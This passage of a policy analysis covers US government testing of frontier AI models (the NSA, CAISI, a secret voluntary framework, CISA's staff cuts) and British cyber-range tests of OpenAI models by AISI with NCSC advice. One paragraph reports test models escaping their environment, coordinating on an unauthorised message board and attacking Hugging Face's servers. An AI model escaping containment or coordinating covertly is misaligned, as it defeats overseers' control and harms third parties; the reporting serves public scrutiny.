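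The NSA also has its own uses for the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One pointed out that access could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. The New York Times had reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

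A developer that submits a model for a security check may therefore want a promise that the NSA will not also use it to break into networks. The order allows for conditions on how the government uses a model, but the actual conditions are not public. Anthropic has particular reason to care about them because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued over the designation.

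### What outsiders lose when the test is secret

Participation in the framework is voluntary, but a developer cannot stop the NSA from classing its model as covered, a point Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes in Breaking Defense. The developer may not see the assessment, because the agencies share results only "as appropriate".

Other people lose more when a test is classified. When CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the frontier, it published its method and scores, so other researchers could dispute them. A power company cannot learn from a classified test which kinds of attack a new model is good at, or which defences stopped it. NIST cannot cite the test in a security control for private companies either, because most of the companies' assessors would not be allowed to read it.

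An incident in July shows the value of prompt publication. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit over government secrecy, cites these reports as the way the field learns. The group argues that researchers working on remedies cannot know whether the government tests for this kind of failure, or whether their work conflicts with its requirements.

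Some secrecy is justified, but the NSA could keep its questions secret and still publish general facts about the test, such as how many attempts a model gets and whether its safeguards are on. CAISI already does this with some of its private benchmarks.

The order may also duplicate the tests of unreleased models that CAISI already runs by agreement with developers. A developer might have to give two agencies access to a new model, under two sets of security terms. Two tests can be useful if they use different tasks, because each may catch what the other misses, but the agencies would still need to plan them together. They could do that in TRAINS, the taskforce that CAISI chairs and the NSA belongs to. In his June letter to the White House, Senator Budd asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together.

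### Two interventions before the framework existed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this export control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Some organisations the government had designated as trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June.

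Section 3 gives Commerce only an advisory role, yet the department took the summer's most forceful action against a model. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, Defense One reported. Commerce's action had therefore cut off staff at the agency that the president had just put at the centre of model testing.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day. Google said on 21 July that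 it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### The framework that only companies may read

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When asked about this, the official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

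The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as the leading developers. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining.

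Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", though the NSA's classified threshold may fill that gap for companies allowed to see it. The reported definition also differs from the one in the order, which refers only to hacking ability and makes no exception for open-weight models.

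During a review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) also described a reported rule that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and took it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would affect companies' internal use of unreleased models, which outside tests seldom cover. But it could equally refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when the government receives a model. The document itself would show which employees are meant.

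The exception for open-weight models is a large one. Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them, so testing before release matters even more than it does for closed models. On the day officials told developers about the exception, Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, was at the Black Hat security conference promoting worldwide adoption of American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration may have wanted to spare American open models a burden that their Chinese rivals would not share. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

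Some makers of open models told Fortune that they did not see the exception as an advantage, because customers might prefer closed products that appeared to have government approval. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had also said they were considering whether to include open-weight models later.

It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. Kosiba's remarks in late August did not establish that any company had submitted a model through it. The framework was still unpublished two months after its completion. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A day later, on 14 October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* on a letter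 from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. They wanted federal agencies to set safety standards and test more rigorously for security threats, including models' ability to escape from test environments.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. It requested only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the rules for choosing trusted partners, not the classified threshold or test. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public still had no official text in early December.

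CAISI's work has been more visible since June, although officials reportedly told it that month to pause its public reports. NIST's news pages list an assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI carried out with Britain's institute, and items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI may also be testing American models. It apparently tested Anthropic's shortly before the June directive, but it has not published results for American models. The public cannot tell whether CAISI's staff help run the NSA's tests.

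### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

Critics on the left and the right say the arrangement is in effect a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. It also argues that the government's "green light" for GPT-5.6 made approval a normal step before release. Adam Thierer of the free-market group R Street told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

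The administration responds that companies choose whether to take part. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials also cite their consultation with developers. No known rule penalises a company for declining to take part.

That disclaimer prevents anyone from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, as BIS did in June.

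It is doubtful that export law gives BIS that power. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, and a public AI service has many foreign users. However, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that BIS itself has said potential access does not count as a release. BIS could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the entry that would have covered model weights.

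Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that courts would immediately thwart any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That may be right about a formal scheme, but courts may not act in time to stop an order that takes effect in 90 minutes. BIS lifted its controls after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on them. A company with a launch planned for next week may also prefer to do as the government asks, even if it expects to win in court a year later.

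In June and early July, the government in effect decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could each offer their model to the public, much as it would under a licensing system. Both episodes came before the framework was complete, however, so they show more about the administration's willingness to intervene than about the framework itself. If a developer released a covered model without submitting it and the government did nothing, that would be the best evidence that the scheme is voluntary. No such release is publicly known, and outsiders might not recognise one because they do not know which models are covered.

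### How the order compares with the proposed split

The order partly fits the proposed split between general cybersecurity bodies and AI institutes. Section 3 is about attacks on ordinary networks, and people who attack and defend networks professionally are well placed to judge when a model has become dangerous to those networks. The order also makes CISA responsible for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is general cybersecurity work, though CISA needs enough staff to do it.

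The order departs from the proposal by giving the measurement of AI models to an intelligence agency without naming the institute that specialises in it. The proposal also relies on AI specialists to turn their findings into guidelines for others, but the order contains no step for doing so. The Treasury's role as a joint lead is hard to explain under either half of the proposal.

As far as is publicly known, the work is now divided in a way the proposal did not foresee. The NSA's role covers closed models whose developers cooperate, and its results are secret, while CAISI publishes findings about Chinese models that anyone can download. The framework does not cover an American company about to release open weights, though the company could still ask CAISI for a test.

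The agencies could bring the arrangement closer to the proposal without changing the order. CAISI could run the unclassified tests under its existing agreements and publish the methods. The NSA could then try its classified tasks on the models that did best, so that a developer would arrange access only once. If the NSA found that models repeatedly broke in through neglected remote-access equipment, for example, it could tell CISA and NIST without identifying the model or the flaw. CISA could warn the owners of such equipment, and NIST could check whether its controls covered that equipment.

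CAISI could also monitor models after release. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any threshold, published or classified, should be only a first screen, because later training can change what a model can do. The order doesn't provide for retesting models after public release, but CAISI's agreements with developers do.

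## CISA's reduced staff and its place in the AI response

Under the proposed split, an AI institute can stay small because general cybersecurity bodies do most of the work. In the United States, CISA is responsible for much of that work, but it had far fewer staff in 2026 than at the start of 2025.

### Staff and budget

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, and its latest published count is 2,389, a fall of about 28%, according to MeriTalk. The real loss is probably larger. Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress in March 2026 that more people had left during that year's shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, and Axios put the total loss at roughly a third. Many of CISA's AI security experts were among those who left. Lisa Einstein, appointed in 2024 as CISA's first chief AI officer, left in 2025, and nobody had replaced her by May 2026.

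Before the cuts, CISA's budget was a little under $3 billion a year. For fiscal year 2027, President Trump proposed cutting it by as much as $707 million. Axios reported that this would eliminate up to 766 full-time jobs, while MeriTalk reported nearly 900. Axios described the 766 jobs as a quarter of the staff, which implies a total of about 3,000, more than CISA employed at the time. Some of the eliminated jobs would therefore probably be vacant already, though CISA would lose the ability to fill them.

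Congress was slow to settle the 2027 figure. The House Appropriations Committee took up the department's funding bill in June (*Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its version on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. In the meantime Congress relied on a stopgap bill, which extended the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information, but only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The bill also extended the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which CISA uses to detect intrusions on civilian agencies' networks.

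While the budget proposal called for fewer staff, the department had started hiring again. On 9 June Andersen said CISA was recruiting 329 people and expected to make about 180 offers that month, according to HSToday's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House subcommittee on 25 June that he wanted about 600 recruits. HSToday's *DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation* reported that this hiring would take a year or more and would come after the Senate confirmed a new director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in September hundreds of people had tentative offers but no start date.

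By late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and CISA planned at least 600 further hires, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). If all of them join and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 3,400 employees, slightly more than before the cuts. If the 400 are part of Mullin's 600, the total will be closer to 3,000. Both estimates start from the published count of 2,389, which is probably too high. Hiring could be delayed if it still depends on a confirmed director, because Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, faces opposition from both parties.

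### April: no access to Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but gave more than 40 companies and other organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. CISA was not one of them, two people told Axios (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*). The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, was among the officials seeking it for more civilian agencies.

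Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but the agency did not have access to it. It is unclear whether the turmoil at CISA had anything to do with this. Andersen told lawmakers that month that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like".

CISA could learn less from a briefing on Mythos than from using the model. Most organisations with access were running it on their own networks to find weaknesses. With access, CISA could have done the same for civilian agencies and learned which kinds of neglected equipment the model broke into most easily. Security teams at banks and power companies often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. CAISI had the model but does not advise power companies. Both agencies belong to the TRAINS taskforce, so CAISI could have passed its findings to CISA, but there is no public account of whether it did.

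### June: new duties and a promise of directives

The executive order of 2 June gave CISA a part in testing models and helping small infrastructure operators, but put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse. When that arrangement appeared in a draft of the order, Axios described it as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying flaws and warning people about them.

Andersen was more optimistic, telling a conference that anyone who searched the order for CISA's name would "see us all over" it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said CISA would help developers secure their models, use AI to defend networks, and help businesses and state governments manage their own use of AI. He promised that federal agencies would have access to certain AI platforms by the end of that week and that binding directives to carry out the order would follow soon.

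He said those directives would include requirements on managing vulnerabilities. The closest match is BOD 26-04, the June directive that requires agencies to set repair deadlines by actual risk. It covers flaws in all kinds of software, which suits CISA's main concern that AI will help attackers find more of them. It does not explain how to limit what an AI agent may do.

By mid-October, CISA had connected the clearinghouse to its own system for handling flaws, replaced the platform that system ran on, and published guidance on agent incidents with the NSA and CAISI. A fairly small team in Washington can do such work. Helping a rural hospital takes more labour, because somebody may have to explain what a tool does, help install it, and answer the phone when the tool reports 300 problems. CISA's staff shortage probably affects this kind of help more than its published guidance.

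### October: the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult infrastructure operators, AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

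None of the four comes from Homeland Security or Commerce, so neither CISA nor CAISI had a named representative. The day after the announcement, Geller wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Four weeks later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the force. Experts warned there that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

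The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days for its work, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its deadline is therefore around mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses of AI, and the control and accountability of models.

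On 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael, the vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

CISA was already working on both subjects through its unfinished reporting rule for infrastructure operators and the October guidance it wrote with the NSA and CAISI on agent incidents. The force could build on this work or create a second set of terms and reporting channels. Duplication is more likely if nobody at its meetings knows the existing terms and channels well.

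By early December there was no public sign that CISA had a seat on the force or a task from it. CISA may still be contributing, because the Associated Press did not present its list of members as complete and agency staff often help such groups without any announcement. Clayton also deals with CISA as acting National Cyber Director. A White House spokesperson told Sabin that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity, and the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) used similar language in late November. One former CISA official expected Clayton's new post to concentrate more authority in the White House.

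### What operators lose, and doubts about CISA's record

People in industry complain mostly about lost contacts. One told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it hard to know whom to share threat information with, and that the remaining employees seemed less free to work with companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that staff turnover and travel restrictions had damaged CISA's relations with industry and other governments and that some partnerships had stopped.

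These contacts matter because an attack may be visible only when somebody compares reports. A water company that sees one strange login may ignore it. If five water companies report the same login to someone they know at CISA, CISA can warn the rest. AI makes this more urgent because an attacker with several AI agents can try many targets in a day.

Former officials also say the White House is losing advice. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Axios that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but no longer had "the bench strength". Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the office that became CISA, thought the agency should be helping to write the plan for AI threats rather than waiting for orders. Another former official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team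 in place".

Daniel and Spaulding worked on the system they are defending, and many of the other critics are anonymous. Some experts thought CISA had done a poor job of protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts. CISA mostly gives advice, which a utility with no money for new equipment may ignore. The complaints show that operators have lost something they valued, but not how many attacks CISA used to prevent.

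The administration and its allies also wanted CISA to do less. Axios quoted a person familiar with Trump's thinking as saying that he associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who defended the security of the 2020 election. Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor, told senators before she took office that CISA had strayed from its mission and should be smaller and more nimble. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Axios that he wanted CISA to help federal agencies find vulnerabilities, install patches and buy technology sensibly.

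A narrower mission need not harm AI security. CISA could drop its election work without affecting how it handles a flaw in an AI assistant, and Lankford's list describes much of the work CISA would do under the proposed split. But the cuts went well beyond elections, and CISA also lost many of its AI specialists and some of its links with industry. A smaller agency with a clear purpose might do well, but CISA lost staff before it began setting its priorities.

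### Generalists and the November memo

In September, Andersen said that as CISA rebuilds, it would recruit infrastructure experts with broad knowledge rather than advisers who specialise in one sector. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

Using generalist advisers makes sense for an agency with too few people. An adviser who knows only dams can't help much when attackers are breaking into hospitals. Many AI-assisted attacks also exploit the same weaknesses in every sector, such as stolen passwords and old remote-access equipment, so a generalist can give good advice on them.

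Generalists will be less useful when the right response depends on how a particular facility works. A hospital may be unable to disconnect a vulnerable scanner because patients need it that afternoon, and a water company may have to test a patch for weeks before installing it on its pumps. CISA would have to learn these details from the operators or from other departments, which depends on the contacts it has lost. It would also depend on CAISI for knowledge of AI models.

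On 2 November Andersen sent CISA's leaders an internal memo on priorities for fiscal year 2027. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* that the agency would focus on disrupting significant cyber threats, reducing weaknesses that affect many organisations, and understanding how infrastructure operators depend on one another. Its main priorities include leading national cyber defence and protecting key infrastructure.

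Assessing dependence on shared AI models would fit well under the memo's goals. If hundreds of hospitals, banks and utilities use agents built on the same model, one way of hijacking that model could affect all of them at once. Estimating the overall danger would require both agencies, because CISA could find out who uses which model and CAISI could find out which attacks work on it.

### Whether to designate AI companies as critical infrastructure

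AI companies could also come under CISA's protection. The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and financial services, and CISA is the lead agency for eight of them. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI as a sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The proposal, written by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, would cover frontier models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

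Designating AI as critical infrastructure would mainly bring AI companies help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free, among the benefits. Designation might also bring some AI companies under CISA's coming rule on incident reports. They would then have to report a theft of model weights, but still not a break-in by their own agents into other organizations' systems.

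Kelly and Maksimov argue that one attack could spread across several sectors because so many organisations rely on a few models. Maksimov preferred CISA as the lead because it already works across departments and knows how a failure in one industry affects others. AI companies also face physical threats, such as the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centres within the past year. CISA advises on physical security as well as software, while CAISI's skill in testing models would be of little help against such attacks.

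Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, agreed that frontier models would probably be covered one day, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. But he predicted a "bureaucratic turf war" over which agency should lead, since Commerce and the Treasury have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump. Advocates for the space and cloud computing industries have also sought designation. Hayden recalled that the space effort was hard partly because every agency had to agree on one lead.

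In July the department introduced ANCHOR-CI, a programme that lets CISA call meetings at short notice with the companies a threat affects. According to Hayden, it also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so CISA could bring in OpenAI or Anthropic without waiting for the government to create a seventeenth sector. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expected such companies to receive a designation eventually, but was not yet sure that ANCHOR-CI would work better than the arrangements the administration had scrapped in 2025. He also warned against telling AI companies to work like the other 16 sectors, because those sectors differ so much in how well they function.

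Designation would fit the proposed split, since protecting buildings, accounts and servers is general security work. But if Congress or the administration added a sector without adding staff, CISA would have to move staff from helping hospitals and water companies to helping some of the richest companies in the world.

### What specialists can do when the general agency is weak

Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can reliably break into a brand of remote-access device that many small water companies use. CAISI can tell the model's developer, which may add a safeguard, and the device's maker, which may write a patch. It can also publish a test so that others can check later models. These steps involve only a few companies, so even a small institute can manage them.

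The next step is to reach the water companies. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and many have no security specialist. CAISI doesn't know who runs them, and it can't order federal agencies to disconnect the same device from their own networks. If it posted a warning on its website, the best-staffed companies, which need it least, would probably read it first.

Other organisations could take over some of CISA's work. Banks have the Treasury and a well-established information-sharing centre. The NSA can help defence contractors. AI developers can warn their customers and give early access to organisations they trust, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But these arrangements favour large or well-connected organisations. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, expected the disruption from AI-discovered flaws to continue. The largest technology companies were already struggling to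 keep up, and smaller companies have fewer people to deal with it.

CAISI can best make up for a weak CISA by using its test results to persuade developers to improve their models' safeguards. This protects everyone whom criminals might have attacked with those models, including water companies that have never heard of CAISI. It does not work for open-weight models, because a criminal can run a copy and remove its safeguards. As open-weight models improve, protection depends more on patches and ordinary security at the organisations under attack, which is CISA's area of responsibility.

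Rebuilding CISA, where hiring has already started, makes more sense than giving CAISI a larger budget, which would not solve the problem. The proposed $707 million cut to CISA is about 70 times CAISI's annual budget. CAISI would also need new legal powers and staff around the country to replace even part of what CISA does, and managing them would distract it from testing models.

Before the new staff arrive, CISA could improve its work with CAISI by appointing a new chief AI officer to receive CAISI's test results, work out which operators the results affect, and tell CAISI what those operators need to know. CISA is recruiting generalists, but it will need at least a few people who can do this work.

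## How Britain and the European Union divide the same work

Britain divides AI security work between a general cybersecurity centre and an AI institute, much as the United States does. The European Union has instead written AI security duties into law and divided enforcement among several bodies, none of which closely resembles CAISI.

### Britain's two bodies

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises everyone in Britain on cybersecurity, from government departments to households. It opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to the foreword of a paper from the defence think tank RUSI (2019), the government's most crucial decision in creating the centre was to put it inside an intelligence agency but open part of its work to the public. The centre's staff can draw on secret reports about foreign hackers when they write advice for a school or a small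 firm.

The NCSC can't fine a company or order it to install a patch. Sector regulators have those powers over essential services such as energy, water and transport under 2018 regulations, and the NCSC gives the regulators technical advice. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would extend this regime to large data centres and require companies to report serious incidents to both the NCSC and their regulator. The government does not publish a separate budget for the NCSC, because its parent agency, GCHQ, gets its money from an account that the three intelligence agencies share.

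The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. No statute created the institute, and it depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

That cooperation has varied. When the government renamed the institute in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the DSIT press release to "continue to work closely" with it on evaluations. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly refusing to submit new models. But in November OpenAI let AISI test a model before release, so its refusal was either temporary or less general than reported.

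It is unclear which ministry AISI now belongs to. On 1 December 2026 its website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but the government's page on DSIT gives 2026 as the year the department closed, with its responsibilities split among three others. In June 2025 DSIT had taken over the directorate responsible for the cyber resilience of public services, which put that work and AISI under one minister. The reorganisation may have separated them again. The NCSC was never part of DSIT, so its cooperation with AISI has always crossed a departmental boundary.

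### One test and the advice that followed

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for practising attacks. That range was small and weakly defended, and AISI then built a series of harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest range.

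Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and it has a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

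GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a technical fault ended its other run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

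The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is informative even though the sample is small. If the runs were independent and the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 less than about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). How far the result applies to other networks is harder to judge and depends on the test conditions.

Most of those conditions made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network had no real users and, unusually for a company today, no cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems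 without first breaking into the computers on the outside of the network (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

However, AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also saw the models do original security research in its ranges for the first time, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools.

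The NCSC published its response on the same day. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a summary by an IT company's news desk, sets out the advice. Organisations should treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. They should then:

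- disconnect from the internet whatever does not need to be there, patch the rest within hours and monitor it continuously
- replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside
- use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, keep tested backups, and practise responding to an incident

The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most worried about organisations that did not meet Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for certifying basic security, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks. The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during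 2027, because AISI's work suggested they were four to six months behind the best closed models.

This is close to the division of work in the American proposal. AISI measured the models, and the NCSC told organisations to respond with ordinary security measures, which it acknowledged were not new. A utility's security manager would already have known about patching, but the test gave that manager a reason to ask for money now.

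However, the test supports the NCSC's advice less than the timing suggests. The NCSC's first priority was to reduce what organisations expose to the internet. Because of the router mistake, the models did not have to get through the network's outer defences, so the test provides the least evidence about that priority. The advice is still sound, since nobody can attack a server over the internet if it isn't connected. But the case for patching within hours rests more on the NCSC's wider experience than on Zero Energy. A second test with the router set correctly would give organisations more evidence of how well a strong outer defence holds.

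People outside also had to wait before they could act. AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the public report came out about two weeks after the launch. The safeguards on the public version reduced the danger during that period. An open-weight model would not have that protection, so a two-week delay would matter much more.

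AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models. The institute said it expected to test other developers' models, but those developers would have to agree unless the models' weights were public. AISI and the NCSC have also written a joint post explaining how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and respond faster.

### A British code that became a European standard

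Zero Energy was about attacks made with AI. Britain's main document on protecting AI systems from attack is the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which DSIT published in January 2025. DSIT developed it with the NCSC and built on guidelines that the NCSC had issued with CISA and other foreign agencies in 2023.

The code contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Many are familiar security measures, such as securing infrastructure, checking suppliers and installing updates. Others adapt an old measure to AI, for example by asking developers to keep records of their training data and of the prompts that configure a system. The code also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. This partly answers the question, which NIST's assessors still face, of which changes to a model require a new assessment.

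The government always meant the code to become an international standard, and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose membership extends beyond the EU and still includes British bodies. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in about three months. A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed, dated December 2025. National standards organisations had to approve the European standard, and they then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. A company in Germany or Spain can therefore follow a largely British text without dealing with the British government.

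The process took less than a year. By December 2026, NIST had spent longer than that preparing its control overlays for AI and still had not published them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because "secure your infrastructure" is much easier to agree on than the exact permissions for an agent that reads email. The standard also does not set an acceptable rate of hijacking or specify how to measure it. An organisation that followed the standard would know that it had to test its agent, but not what counts as a good result.

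Britain has done this before with internet-connected consumer devices. In 2018 it published a voluntary code on their security, also with 13 points. ETSI made the code into a European standard in 2020, and since April 2024 British law has required manufacturers to follow a few of its most important provisions, including a ban on universal default passwords. The same could happen with AI, though the government would first have to decide which of the 13 principles are precise enough to enforce.

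ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, carries less legal weight in the EU than its name suggests. Under EU product laws, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to have met the legal requirement the standard covers. The European Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Following EN 304 223 may be good evidence of careful work, but it does not create this presumption. A company that sells high-risk AI in Europe may therefore need to compare two European standards on the same subject.

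### The EU's two laws and the bodies that apply them

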